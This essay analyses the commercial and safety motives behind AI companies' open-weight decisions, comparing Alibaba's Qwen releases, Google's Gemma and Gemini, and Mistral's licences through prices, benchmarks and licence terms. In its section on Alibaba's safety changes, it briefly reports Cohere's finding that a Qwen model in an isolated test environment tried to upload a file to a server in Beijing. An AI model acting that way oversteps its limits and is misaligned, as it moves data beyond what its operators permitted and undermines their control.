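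Alibaba also sells access to other developers' models, which weakens the case for opening Max. According to the same summary, its managers told investors that these models brought in a substantial amount, though less than Qwen did, at similar profit margins. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max were already running side by side on Alibaba's own chips. If Alibaba earns about as much from hosting a rival's open model as from hosting its own, the thriving ecosystem that Wu described doesn't have to include Alibaba's best model, because other companies can supply the models. But Moonshot's licence entitles it to bargain with a host as large as Alibaba, so those margins may not last.

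Wu expected demand for computing power to keep exceeding supply. As with Moonshot in July, this shortage makes s, the share of profit lost by opening, small. But Alibaba also gains little from extra demand that it can't serve, so G is small too. Outsiders can't tell which effect was larger.

Several leaders of the Qwen team left Alibaba in early 2026. About half a year later, Alibaba opened the largest model it had ever built, so the departures can't have settled whether the company would retreat from open models.

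### Why August?

Competition from Kimi K3 probably best explains the August release. Moonshot, Z.ai and others had taken the lead in open models while Alibaba kept its Max line closed. By the time Qwen3.8-Max went on sale, customers could already download Kimi K3, which scored slightly higher and cost less per task. Alibaba could therefore expect less income from selling Qwen3.8-Max exclusively, and had less to lose by publishing it.

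The details fit this reading. The licence made the largest hosts negotiate, and the lack of image input and support for long prompts gave customers a reason to use Alibaba's own service. Both limited the share of sales Alibaba would lose, which a company releasing weights out of principle would not have needed to do.

The timing suggests a link to K3 but doesn't prove one. Training a model of this size takes months, and Alibaba might have decided to open it before anyone outside Moonshot had seen K3. Alibaba also had another reason to want attention that month. 饶 notes that it raised HK$80 billion in August by selling new shares and said it would spend all of the money on AI. Investors deciding whether to buy the shares may have been glad to see a Qwen model near the top of the rankings, though a closed model could have ranked there too.

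Wu's stated reason for the August release was demand for the cloud. Safety doesn't explain the decision well. K3 was already public, so publishing a slightly weaker model added little danger. That might have made the release acceptable, but it wouldn't have given Alibaba a reason to want it.

### Why not November?

Alibaba opened a limited preview of Qwen4-Max on 11 November and put it on general sale five days later, according to TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026). The company seems to have given no reason for withholding the weights. PyTorchKR found no mention of the weights in the launch post. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) reported that the model was not open but gave no explanation from Alibaba, and accounts of the 19 November investor call don't include one either.

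The results for the two quarters don't support the idea that losses alone led Alibaba to close its flagship again. When Alibaba opened Qwen3.8-Max in August, its AI division had just lost 13.9 billion yuan in three months, and the whole company had spent 44.7 billion yuan more than it brought in. Both figures had improved by November, when Alibaba went back to keeping its flagship closed.

The outlook had become worse, however. On the November call, according to 饶, Wu said that Alibaba's heaviest investment would come in 2027 and the first half of 2028, and that the company expected positive cash flow only in the second half of 2028. Wu forecast that cloud revenue would grow by 30 to 45 per cent in the next year, slower than the 53 per cent it had just reported, and blamed new export controls on computing power and uncertain supplies. Alibaba might also reduce its long-term building plans.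 A company that expects scarce chips and two more years of heavy spending has reason to want more income from each chip, and exclusive models are one way to get it. (Export controls on chips are a different matter from China's draft controls on exporting large models, which might also have played a part.)

Alibaba may also have kept the flagship closed to help meet a sales target. It had promised investors that yearly revenue from model services would reach 30 billion yuan by December. Six weeks before that deadline, it launched a new flagship that customers could buy only from Alibaba, which would help to reach the target. This is the most specific commercial motive in the record, but it is inferred from the dates, and nobody at Alibaba has linked the launch to the target.

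Competition explains August well, but the evidence for it here is less clear. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, Qwen4-Max scored 75.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 74.2. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, Stan relays that Qwen4-Max scored only 48.5, against 59.6 for Opus 5.5 and 67.2 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1. PyTorchKR counted four of the sixteen benchmarks in Alibaba's launch post on which Qwen4-Max came first. Alibaba had a better model than in August, but it still had equals, so its exclusive value had probably risen without becoming enormous.

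K3 may have pushed Alibaba to open one model, but Alibaba kept the next one closed in November, when rivals were just as strong. Perhaps it had learned something from three months of selling an open flagship, such as how many customers went to other hosts, or how few came to its cloud because of the free weights. Alibaba hasn't published those numbers, which would settle the question.

The August licence allowed Alibaba to publish the weights and still demand payment from large hosts. Alibaba could have used it again but instead withheld the weights altogether, which suggests that the licence protected too little. Small hosts could undercut Alibaba without paying, and large businesses could run the model internally for free.

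### A lower price for a closed model

One might expect a company that has just made itself the only seller of a model to charge more for it. Alibaba charged less.

| | Qwen3.8-Max (open) | Qwen4-Max (closed) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Million input tokens | $2.00 | $1.50 | −25% |
| Million output tokens | $6.00 | $4.50 | −25% |
| Active parameters | 95 billion | 71 billion | −25% |
| Average cost of a task on Work360 | $4.43 | $1.67 | −62% |

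Work360 is Alibaba's internal test of office work. The cost of a task fell further than the price of a token because Qwen4-Max used 24 to 35 per cent fewer tokens per task and Alibaba cut the price of cached input by 70 per cent. Cached input is text that the service has processed recently and can reuse. An AI agent working through a long job sends much of the same text again at every step, so this discount greatly reduces the cost of running it.

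The price fell by 25 per cent, and so did the number of active parameters, which largely determines how much computing each token takes. Alibaba may simply have passed on a saving and kept its profit margin unchanged, in which case the price cut would not count against the commercial reading. The match could be a coincidence, since serving costs also depend on memory, chips and how fully a company uses them.

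Rivals also limit what Alibaba can charge. Closing Qwen4-Max stopped other companies from selling it, but customers who dislike Alibaba's terms can still rent Kimi K3 from many hosts. Alibaba might earn more as the only seller of Qwen4-Max, even at a lower price, if enough customers come. On the Work360 figures, it now takes in $1.67 for a job that used to bring in $4.43, so it has to sell about 2.7 times as many jobs to earn the same revenue.

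The price cut rules out higher prices as Alibaba's reason for closing the model, but it gives little evidence about whether Alibaba closed it to keep the sales.

### The safety changes

Alibaba described more safety work on Qwen4-Max than one would expect if its motives were purely commercial. It removed data on attack skills and added safety training, as described earlier, but deliberately kept data for defensive jobs such as finding and repairing software flaws.

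Stan connects these changes to criticism of earlier Qwen models. In October the Canadian AI company Cohere said that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, running in an isolated test environment, had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing. An incident like this might make a company more cautious about what it publishes, but it is an odd reason to offer the next model only as a service, because customers of the service send their files to Alibaba anyway.

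A better safety argument is that anyone with the weights could retrain the model to restore the attack skills. Alibaba can prevent that by withholding the weights, so filtering the data and withholding the weights could be two parts of one policy. Retraining a model this large would be expensive, but a government or a well-funded criminal group could afford it.

This argument has several difficulties. Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi K3 remain available to anyone, and Alibaba can't recall its earlier weights. In November, it could therefore have prevented only the danger that Qwen4-Max would add beyond those models. That added danger may be real, but if Alibaba measured it, none of the launch coverage mentions the result. And if the filtering worked, Qwen4-Max should be safer to publish than its predecessor, relative to its general ability.

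Alibaba also used size to decide which models to open. It promised from the start to release the small and medium-sized Qwen4 models openly, apparently without making their release conditional on any test of dangerous skills.

On balance, commercial motives explain Alibaba's conduct better than safety concerns do. They account for the August release, the licence, the missing features and the division by size. They account less completely for the November closure, because neither Alibaba's losses nor its competitors had changed as one would expect. Safety concerns could have contributed in November, but one would then have to explain why Alibaba had them at that point and not three months earlier.

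### The open Qwen4 models so far

Alibaba published the first of the promised models, Qwen4-35B-A3B, on 4 December 2026, eighteen days after the flagship went on sale. Qwen's download page on Hugging Face lists the licence as Apache 2.0. Alibaba also released a more compact copy alongside it. *Alibaba Open-Sources Qwen4-35B-A3B, the First Open Qwen 4 Model* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the team says more models are coming. Many developers had hoped for a 27-billion-parameter successor to the popular Qwen3.8-27B, but Alibaba had not released one.

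The new model uses the Qwen4 design, reads images as well as text, and accepts a million tokens in a prompt. Unlike the open Qwen3.8-Max, it doesn't seem to lack anything that Alibaba's hosted version has. After compression it needs 18 gigabytes of memory, so some home computers can run it, according to 智东西's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026), a Chinese technology report from release day.

It scored 25 on Artificial Analysis's index, the highest of any model with fewer than 150 billion parameters. Qwen3.8-27B scored 20, down from 52 in August, because the index had become much harder. A task in the index cost $0.55, about a sixth of what it cost with Qwen3.8-27B.

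The small, free model scored 61.8 on DeepSWE, compared with 75.7 for Qwen4-Max, the large model that Alibaba sells. Alibaba also offers the small model through its API, at 0.4 yuan (about $0.06) per million input tokens and 2.4 yuan ($0.36) per million output tokens. Qwen4-Max costs 25 times as much for input and more than 12 times as much for output. Customers whose programming jobs the small model can handle have little reason to pay for the large one, so a tiered release risks cannibalising the large model's sales.

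The tiers still perform differently on harder work. On FrontierCode, a more demanding programming test, Qwen4-35B-A3B scored 16.1, well below the 27.1 of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the 125-billion-parameter model that Alibaba opened in August. The smaller model beat it on DeepSWE, so customers can't assume that a good result on one kind of programming carries over to another.

Competition seems to influence Alibaba's smaller releases too. On 21 November Thinking Machines Lab, an American company co-founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released Inkling 2 Mini, a model of similar size that matched Qwen3.8-27B on the index at about a sixth of the cost per task. Less than two weeks later, Alibaba responded with a free model that scored five points more and cost slightly less to run. It has made no comparable promise about Qwen4-Max. The only Max model available to download is still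 the one from August, without its image input or support for its longest prompts.

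## Google: Gemma in the open, Gemini behind a service

Since February 2024, Google has published the weights of its Gemma models while keeping the flagships of its stronger family, Gemini, closed. It has never opened a Gemini flagship, so unlike Alibaba, it has not reversed its policy.

### Four generations of Gemma

The table gives each generation's launch date. Google added some of the sizes later.

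| Launched | Generation | Sizes (billions of parameters) | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 February 2024 | Gemma | 2, 7 | Google's own terms |
| 27 June 2024 | Gemma 2 | 2.6, 9, 27 | Google's own terms |
| 12 March 2025 | Gemma 3 | 0.27, 1, 4, 12, 27 | Google's own terms |
| 2 April 2026 | Gemma 4 | 5.1, 8, 12, 26, 31 | Apache 2.0 |

The first two sizes come from Google's *Gemma releases* (2024). Google had published smaller language models before, such as BERT in 2018, but had kept the models behind its chatbot closed. According to the encyclopedia entry *Gemma (language model)*, several publications saw the Gemma launch as a response to Meta's open models and a reversal of Google's habit of keeping its AI proprietary, which is a little too simple given the earlier releases.

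The largest Gemma has barely grown since June 2024, from 27 billion parameters to 31 billion, while Alibaba has published models many times larger. Google chooses Gemma's sizes to suit hardware that people already have. Its launch post, *Gemma 4*, says that the two largest models each fit on a single 80-gigabyte processor and that compressed copies run on home graphics cards. The two smallest are for phones and other small devices. *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (Lacombe and Martins, 2026) explains that Google added the 12-billion-parameter model in June for laptops.

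Gemma became more open legally in 2026, when Google replaced its own terms with the Apache 2.0 licence. Google says it made the change because developers asked for it. The old terms allowed commercial use but banned a list of harmful uses, and they let Google restrict anyone it believed was breaking the rules. Apache 2.0 has no such conditions. It also doesn't make large hosts pay, unlike Alibaba's licence for Qwen3.8-Max.

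Google describes Gemma 4 as built from "the same world-class research and technology as Gemini 3". This means the two families share methods, not that Gemma is a smaller version of Gemini or contains any of its weights. Google trained Gemma 3, for example, by distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger one. Someone who downloads Gemma benefits from Google's research on large models but can't use Gemma to reconstruct Gemini.

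Gemma 4 was still the newest generation on 23 November 2026, according to Google DeepMind's *Google Gemma Open Models*, the family's documentation site. Google has kept adding specialist models. In October, it released EmbeddingGemma 2, which turns text and images into lists of numbers that a search system can compare. Dua and Schechter Vera (2026), in *EmbeddingGemma 2*, recommend it for uses where privacy matters most. In early December, Google released CellGemma, a version of Gemma 4 that predicts how cells respond to drugs, according to Razzaq (2026) in *Google DeepMind Releases CellGemma, an Open Model for Cell Drug Response*.

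### How far Gemma trails Gemini

Artificial Analysis's index covers both Gemma and Gemini. The company has made it much harder since April, and scores are comparable only within a version, so each row of this table uses scores from a single version.

| Index version | Gemma 4 31B | Gemini model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0, early 2026 | 39 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview: 48 | 9 |
| 4.3, September 2026 | 15 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview: 30 | 15 |
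| 4.3, September 2026 | 15 | Gemini 4 Argon: 53 | 38 |
| 5.0, November 2026 | 4 | Gemini 4 Neon: 61 | 57 |

The Gemma scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4* (2026), *Gemma 4 31B vs Claude Sonnet 4.6* and *Gemma 4 31B*. The first row is based on the assumption that the index was still on version 4.0 when Gemma 4 came out, which seems likely. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* gives the score for Gemini 3 Pro Preview on that version.

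The second row is the fairest comparison of the two tiers at launch, because Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was Google's flagship when Gemma 4 appeared. It scored twice as high as the best Gemma. Since then Google has replaced its flagship several times but has not replaced the largest Gemma. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) records a 23-point gain over Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and its *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports that Neon, released on 18 November, was Google's fourth model in seven weeks. The 57-point gap is therefore between a new model and one more than seven months old. A score of 4 is also so close to zero that the index no longer shows much about what Gemma 4 does well.

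Gemma 4 scores below Gemini 3 Pro on the index. Its closest match among earlier Gemini models is probably Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's flagship in mid-2025, but the evidence for this comes from a different kind of test, the Arena leaderboard. There, people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, and the votes are used to calculate a rating like a chess player's. Google reported a rating of 1470 for Gemini 2.5 Pro in the summer of 2025, and a Google DeepMind chart gives Gemma 4 31B a rating of 1451. If both ratings were on the same scale, voters would prefer Gemini 2.5 Pro about 53 times in 100. On this measure, the best Gemma model was about ten months behind Google's flagship models when it came out.

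That figure probably overstates Gemma's ability. Arena ratings shift as new models join, and a vote on a chat answer doesn't test whether a model can finish a long task. Gemma 4 was weakest on that kind of work in April, when Artificial Analysis compared it with a similar Qwen model.

Google also sells cheaper models called Gemini Flash. Customers deciding whether to pay Google will often compare the free Gemma with Flash rather than with the flagship, and Gemma was a poor substitute even for Flash. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 41 on the September index, 26 points above Gemma 4 31B.

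### What Google gets in return

Google gives up very little revenue by opening Gemma. Ten companies sell access to the 31-billion-parameter model, typically for $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.40 per million output tokens with its reasoning mode off. Google offers it free through its API. Neon costs $3 for input and $15 for output, which is 20 times and more than 37 times as much. By the earlier rule, almost any gain to the rest of Google's business would justify opening Gemma.

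Some of that gain may come from phones. In the Gemma 4 launch post, Google invites Android developers to build on the two smallest models now and says their work will be compatible with Gemini Nano 4, the model it is preparing for Android phones. Developers can thus have apps ready before the phone model arrives. At this size, the open Gemma and proprietary Gemini models differ mostly in how Google releases them.

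Cloud computing is another. The same post says developers can run Gemma on their own machines, then lists the Google Cloud services they can move to when they need more computing power. It also recommends Gemma to "sovereign organizations", meaning governments and others that want control over their own data and systems. Some of them couldn't use Gemini as a hosted service. India's National Health Authority, for example, uses Gemma 4 to turn medical reports into standard digital records in an app with more than 100 million downloads, according to *Inside the Gemmaverse* (Farabet and Lacombe, 2026).

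Google has published figures for how many developers it reaches, but not for what those developers are worth to it. Downloads of Gemma rose from 400 million in April to a billion in August. The Next Web's *Google says Gemma has passed a billion downloads* adds that the total excludes copies built into Android and Chrome. In both months, however, Google reported more than 100,000 published variants. Downloads are easy to inflate, since automated systems may fetch the same files repeatedly, so the number of variants is a better sign of how many people build on Gemma. Alibaba claimed about three times as many downloads and variants for Qwen that August.

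Gemma is also an American alternative to Chinese open models, and Google has long promoted it as a rival to them. When Gemma 3 came out in March 2025, two months after DeepSeek R1, Google said that it outperformed DeepSeek-V3 (Fortune, 2025). In April 2026 Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, called the Gemma 4 models "the best open models in the world for their respective sizes" (The Next Web, 2026). The Arena ratings partly supported his claim, with Gemma 4 31B within five points of GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, both far larger Chinese models. But Artificial Analysis put Gemma 4 31B three points behind the slightly smaller Qwen3.5 27B, which used about two and a half times as many tokens to reach its score. Constellation Research's *Google launches Gemma 4 open-source LLM family* noted that Chinese models held most of the top places among open models on Arena.

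By December, Gemma had become a weak answer to Chinese models. Gemma 4 31B scores 4 on the current index, compared with 25 for Alibaba's Qwen4-35B-A3B and a median of 10 for open models of this size. If Google's main purpose were to keep developers from adopting Chinese models, it would probably have released a newer or larger Gemma by now.

### The 124-billion-parameter Gemma

Google may already have a larger Gemma model than those it has released. Around Gemma 4's launch in April, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, mentioned a 124-billion-parameter version on X, then apparently removed the reference. In a Reddit post titled *Will Gemma 4 124B MoE open as well?*, cgs019283 wondered whether the model had outperformed Gemini 3 Flash-Lite, one of the cheapest models Google sells.

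This is a user's guess, and the only evidence for it in the post is the deletion. Google could have dropped the model because it performed badly, needed more safety testing or was never meant for release. If the guess were true, it would be unusually direct evidence of a company withholding a model to protect sales.

The commercial worry, at least, would be reasonable. Willison (2026) pointed out in August that the free Qwen3.8-27B had the same index score as GPT-5.6 Luna, which OpenAI sells. An open Gemma four times the size of the current one could similarly take business from Google's own Flash-Lite or Flash.

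### Reasons for keeping Gemini closed

In a February 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, a week after the first Gemma launch, Hassabis gave a safety reason for not opening every model. He supported open science in general but asked how anyone would stop criminals or hostile states from using open general-purpose models to do harm. He had not heard a convincing answer from people who wanted to open everything. The concern applies to Gemma too, but far more to a model as capable as Gemini.

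Google turned part of this concern into policy in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. The framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could do severe harm without extra protection, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. For models that reach such a level, it calls for stronger security against theft of the weights, because a thief could strip out the safeguards. Later versions recommend a degree of security for each level.

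The framework covers theft rather than voluntary release, but the same reasoning applies, because protecting a model's weights from theft is pointless if Google then posts them online. Below the critical levels, the framework gives Google no particular reason to keep weights closed. It also can't be the original reason for closing Gemini, which Google had launched as a closed family five months earlier.

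Google says less about the commercial reason for keeping Gemini closed. Its launch post for Gemma 4 says the open models complement Gemini, so that developers have "both open and proprietary tools", but it doesn't explain why Gemini is proprietary.

The size of the business suggests an answer. By July 2026 customers were sending 22 billion tokens a minute through Google's API, according to Aragon Research's *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2*. That is about 220 trillion a week, nearly four times what all the models on OpenRouter together handled in a week of that month, by Taboga's figures. Much of Google's traffic probably goes to cheap Flash models, so the revenue is harder to estimate. Alphabet, Google's parent company, counts sales of Gemini to businesses as part of Google Cloud in its annual reports and doesn't state them separately.

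### Why the motives can't be separated here

Alibaba's policy changes could be compared with what else changed at the time. Google has kept the same policy throughout, releasing Gemma openly and offering Gemini only as a service. Both motives predict this policy, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

Google came under pressure in 2026. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had said Gemini 3.5 Pro would arrive in June, but it still hadn't been released in early September, when Google's best model ranked tenth on the Artificial Analysis index, according to Fortune (2026). Alibaba had released its flagship openly in August, when it was behind its rivals, but Google kept its own closed. Google's policy might rest on something firmer than market position, such as concern about misuse. But Google had a huge API business to protect even with the tenth-best model, so a purely commercial company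 could have made the same choice.

Google's launch of its next flagships is just as ambiguous. It offered Argon only to selected users in September and did the same with Carbon in October, as Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports. A company might restrict access this way to watch for misuse before a wider release, or because it is short of processors.

Google seems to divide its open and closed models more for commercial reasons than for protection, since the division follows size and general quality. It has also released specialist biology models such as CellGemma openly, and it dropped its ban on harmful uses when it adopted Apache 2.0. Neither is strong evidence of carelessness, because predicting how cells respond to drugs is far from making a weapon, and the old ban was hard to enforce. Keeping the largest models closed also gives some protection, whatever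 Google's reason for doing it.

Google's decision to keep retired Gemini models closed is harder to explain by either danger or lost sales. If Gemma 4 is close to Gemini 2.5 Pro, publishing the older model's weights would add little danger and lose Google few sales. xAI released Grok 2.5 in a similar position. Google may think the weights would reveal too much about how it builds Gemini, or that few people would want a large, outdated model. Both are business reasons, but neither is about protecting revenue from the old model.

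The newest Gemma is larger than the first and has a freer licence, so none of this amounts to a retreat from openness. The only sign of one is that Gemma releases are slowing. The gap between generations has grown from four months to more than eight and then to nearly thirteen, while Google has started to replace its flagship every few weeks. If that continues, Gemma could fall much further behind without Google announcing a change of policy.

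If Google withheld a small Gemma because the model had failed a test for biological or cyber risks, that would suggest a safety motive, whereas publishing the 124-billion-parameter model once a much better Flash was on sale would suggest a commercial one. Either decision would be stronger evidence of Google's motives than anything it has done so far.

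## Mistral: free and paid models from a company that must sell models

Arthur Mensch, previously at Google DeepMind, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, both from Meta, founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023, according to Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*. Google pays for its free models with income from search, advertising and cloud computing, but Mistral has no such business and depends on investors' money and what it can sell. For a time it kept its best model closed, as one would expect of such a company, but anyone can now download its most capable model, Mistral Large 4.

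### Three years of releases

The table lists Mistral's main general-purpose models up to the end of October 2026. Most of the dates come from Mistral AI's blog.

| Launched | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| 27 September 2023 | Mistral 7B | Open, Apache 2.0 |
| 26 February 2024 | Mistral Large | Closed |
| 24 July 2024 | Mistral Large 2 | Published for research only |
| 7 May 2025 | Mistral Medium 3 | Closed |
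| 2 December 2025 | Mistral Large 3 | Open, Apache 2.0 |
| 16 March 2026 | Mistral Small 4 | Open, Apache 2.0 |
| April 2026 | Mistral Medium 3.5 | Open, modified MIT licence |
| 6 October 2026 | Mistral Large 4 | Open since 29 October, but hosts need a licence |

Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral Small 4* (2026) says that Small 4 combined skills Mistral had split among separate models for reasoning, images and programming. Mistral kept its Medium models closed until it released Medium 3.5 openly. heise online's *Mistral AI* reports that Mistral also made Medium 3.5 the standard model in its assistant, Le Chat, so the company was giving away the model behind its main product.

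Mistral also released specialist models in 2026. In March it published the weights of Voxtral TTS, a text-to-speech model, and in August it published those of Shieldstral, which screens content for safety. In June it released OCR 4, which reads documents, as a product that customers can install on their own machines.

### The closed flagship of 2024

Mistral made its name with Mistral 7B, which anyone could use for any purpose. Five months later it launched a flagship model, Mistral Large, that was not available to download. Customers could buy access from Mistral or through Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Mistral AI's *Au Large* (2024) ranked the model second, after OpenAI's GPT-4, among models generally available through an API, using benchmarks Mistral had chosen.

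Microsoft also gave Mistral's engineers access to its supercomputers and invested €15 million, which would convert into shares at the next funding round, according to SiliconANGLE's *Now a Microsoft partner, Mistral AI challenges OpenAI with three new LLMs* (2024). The investment was tiny next to the $13 billion Microsoft had put into OpenAI, but the partnership divided European lawmakers. While the EU was drafting its AI Act, French representatives had argued on Mistral's behalf for lighter oversight of powerful models, and the French government had promoted the company as a home-grown rival to American companies. Many developers took the closed flagship model as a sign that Mistral was abandoning open models.

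Mensch replied on X that Mistral was still committed to open-weight models and asked for patience, since there was a limit to what it had been able to do with 1,500 processors. He told the newspaper Le Monde that Mistral would keep two product lines and that commercial sales would pay for its expensive research. Mistral published the weights of another model, Mixtral 8x22B, seven weeks after launching Large.

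Mensch's explanation was about money. It also fits the earlier example of a startup that needs cash for its next training run.

### Free for researchers, paid for by businesses

In July 2024 Mistral tried something between the two, publishing the weights of Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters, under a research licence. It had introduced a similar "non-production" licence in May, on the day it launched its programming model Codestral.

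Mistral's research licence lets anyone copy, alter and share Large 2, but only for research with no direct or indirect connection to business. A doctoral student can retrain the model and publish the result, but an engineer at a bank can't use it to summarise a memo, or even run a trial meant to lead to revenue. No company may host it for others, even free of charge. The same limits apply to the model's output, although Mistral claims no ownership of it. A business that wants to do any of these things must ask Mistral for a separate licence, which Mistral can refuse.

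Under Apache 2.0, a business can do all of this without asking or paying anyone. It mainly has to pass on the licence text and mark the files it has changed. If a user breaches the research licence, Mistral can also end their rights under it, and the user must then delete every copy.

The research licence is a kind of versioning in which everyone gets the same weights and the licence terms determine who pays. Researchers, who would have paid little, test the model and publish their findings, which helps businesses decide whether to buy it.

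The licence is hard to enforce because Mistral can't see what a company runs on its own servers. A bank with a legal department will probably comply, but a small firm might not. The licence also discourages the people most likely to bring in customers. Developers often try a free model at work before asking their employer to pay, and this licence requires permission even for the trial. In the earlier rule, the licence keeps s (the share of profit lost by opening) low, but it also limits G (the gain in other business), because nobody can build a company on the model without first making a deal with Mistral.

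Mistral seems to have decided that the drawbacks of its research licence outweighed the benefits. When it launched Small 3 in January 2025, it said it would gradually move away from that licence and use Apache 2.0 for its general-purpose models.

### What Mistral sells

In February 2026 Mensch said Mistral's annualised revenue (a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve) was more than $400 million, up from about $20 million a year earlier. Mistral doesn't publish a breakdown, so outsiders can't tell how much of that revenue comes from the API.

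Mistral has many other products, though. Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* lists models, infrastructure, computing capacity and finished products, and says the company works with more than 125 large businesses, including Airbus, ASML and HSBC. Some customers pay Mistral to install models on their own machines. Others use Forge, a system launched in March 2026 for building models from a company's private data. Mistral began offering a computing service in June 2025 and a programme for governments in July 2025.

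Mistral also owns some of its machines. It trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia processors in its own European data centres and served the preview from the same equipment, according to Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral Large 4*. The cluster draws about 10 megawatts. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Nolan this was "a fraction of what all the competitors use".

Openness helps to sell these services because nobody can cut off a customer that runs the weights on its own computers. Stock said that customers in finance, manufacturing and healthcare ask above all for "business continuity", because they fear losing access to closed models. That had happened recently, in June 2026, when a US export-control directive forced Anthropic to suspend two of its models for nearly three weeks.

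However, a private copy of a closed model would protect the bank almost as well if the contract let it keep the copy. With public weights, the bank could also hire someone else to run the model if Mistral failed or raised its prices, which is attractive to the bank but a disadvantage for Mistral.

None of this yet pays for training the way Google's advertising does, so investors cover the rest. Euronews' *French start-up Mistral AI raises €3 billion in Samsung-led round* (2026) reported the company's latest funding on 8 September. The deal valued Mistral at more than €21 billion. Seven weeks later, it could afford to publish its flagship, which it perhaps couldn't in February 2024.

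### A larger model open, a smaller one closed

Mistral has sometimes opened a larger model while keeping a smaller one closed, the reverse of what a simple commercial theory predicts. In December 2025, it published the weights of Large 3, which has 675 billion parameters, under Apache 2.0, while Medium 3 stayed closed. Mistral hadn't disclosed Medium 3's size, but customers could run a private copy on as few as four processors. In October 2024, it had published Ministral 8B for research and kept Ministral 3B proprietary.

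Large 3 may not have been Mistral's best product, despite its size. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) called it "our most capable model to date", which counts against this, but the most capable model isn't necessarily the one that sells best. Medium 3 had already been on sale for seven months, and businesses had built on it. A week after Large 3, Mistral released Devstral 2, a much smaller programming model, under a licence that excluded companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue. Mistral seems to have put tighter restrictions on the model that businesses were more likely to pay for.

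Competition had probably also reduced what Mistral could earn from Large 3. Microsoft, which offers the model to cloud customers, described it as the "strongest fully open model developed outside of China". Customers willing to use Chinese models could already download strong alternatives, so Mistral couldn't have charged much for exclusive access. Its API prices at launch support this. Output from Large 3 cost less than output from the smaller Medium 3, at $1.50 per million tokens compared with $2, although input cost more, at $0.50 compared with $0.40.

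But Chinese models competed with Medium 3 too, so competition alone doesn't explain why Mistral treated Medium 3 and Large 3 differently. Hardware requirements may help explain it. At one byte per parameter, Large 3's weights take up 675 gigabytes, more than eight 80-gigabyte processors can hold. Many customers would rather rent a model that size, and some would rent it from Mistral. A model that runs on four processors is easier for customers or small hosts to run without Mistral.

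The rule from earlier can produce this result because it depends on profit, not size. Suppose, with invented figures, that Medium 3 would earn $100 million if closed and lose 60 per cent of that if opened, while Large 3 would earn $50 million if closed and lose 30 per cent if opened. Opening Medium would cost Mistral $60 million, and opening Large would cost $15 million. If either release brought in $40 million of other business, Mistral should open Large and keep Medium closed.

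Income from installation and support would help Mistral afford any open release, but it doesn't explain why the company opened Large 3 and not Medium, since it already sold private installations of Medium 3 without publishing the model. Competition better explains the release of Large 3. The most likely reasons for keeping Medium closed are that it was already selling and is easy to host.

Mistral's longer record mostly fits. It kept its flagship closed when it claimed second place in the world, and released the flagship's weights once Chinese developers were giving away models as good or better. Between the two, it published the weights of Large 2 the day after Meta released Llama 3.1 405B. Medium 3 is the exception, because Mistral kept it closed in May 2025 even though the company was no longer near the top. By April 2026 it had opened the Medium line as well.

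### Large 4 and the licence for hosts

Mistral has released the weights of Large 4, which it calls the largest and most capable model it has built, so it does not open only its second-best work. The model has about a trillion parameters. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates the release of the weights to 29 October, about three weeks after the preview.

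However, it is far from the frontier. In *Mistral Large 4*, Cornelißen (2026) gives these scores from Artificial Analysis's index on release day.

| Model | Score | Cost per task | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | | Closed |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | | Closed |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32 | $0.60 | Open |
| GLM-5.3 | 32 | $5.01 | Open |
| Mistral Large 4 | 26 | $2.06 | Open |

Five weeks later Alibaba's small, free Qwen4-35B-A3B came within a point of it. Large 4 does better at programming. It led the open models on FrontierCode with 19.7 per cent, though Opus 5.5 scored 46. Stock also called it the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, but a chart in Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4 (Le Chonk) is now open weight* shows two Chinese open models ahead of it on a broad index of defensive security work.

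These rivals left Mistral little room to charge more. It had listed the preview at $1.36 per million input tokens and $4.18 per million output tokens. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4*, its documentation page for the model, now lists $0.70 and $2.10, about half as much. Other hosts need Mistral's permission to sell the model, so the price cut was probably a response more to cheaper Chinese models than to hosts selling Mistral's own model for less.

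That need for permission comes from a new licence, which is stricter than Large 3's but much looser than the research licence.

| Use by a business | Large 2 (research licence) | Large 3 (Apache 2.0) | Large 4 (new licence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal work | Needs permission | Free | Free |
| A fixed feature in a product | Needs permission | Free | Free |
| Selling hosted access | Needs permission | Free | Needs permission |

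Selling hosted access means letting outsiders use the model through an API or similar service that gives them real control over its input. A company that does this, or has an affiliate that does, needs a licence from Mistral for any commercial use of Large 4, so the free uses in the last column don't apply to it. Resellers that only pass requests to someone else's machines are exempt. Cornelißen notes that the boundary is unclear for products that let customers write almost any prompt.

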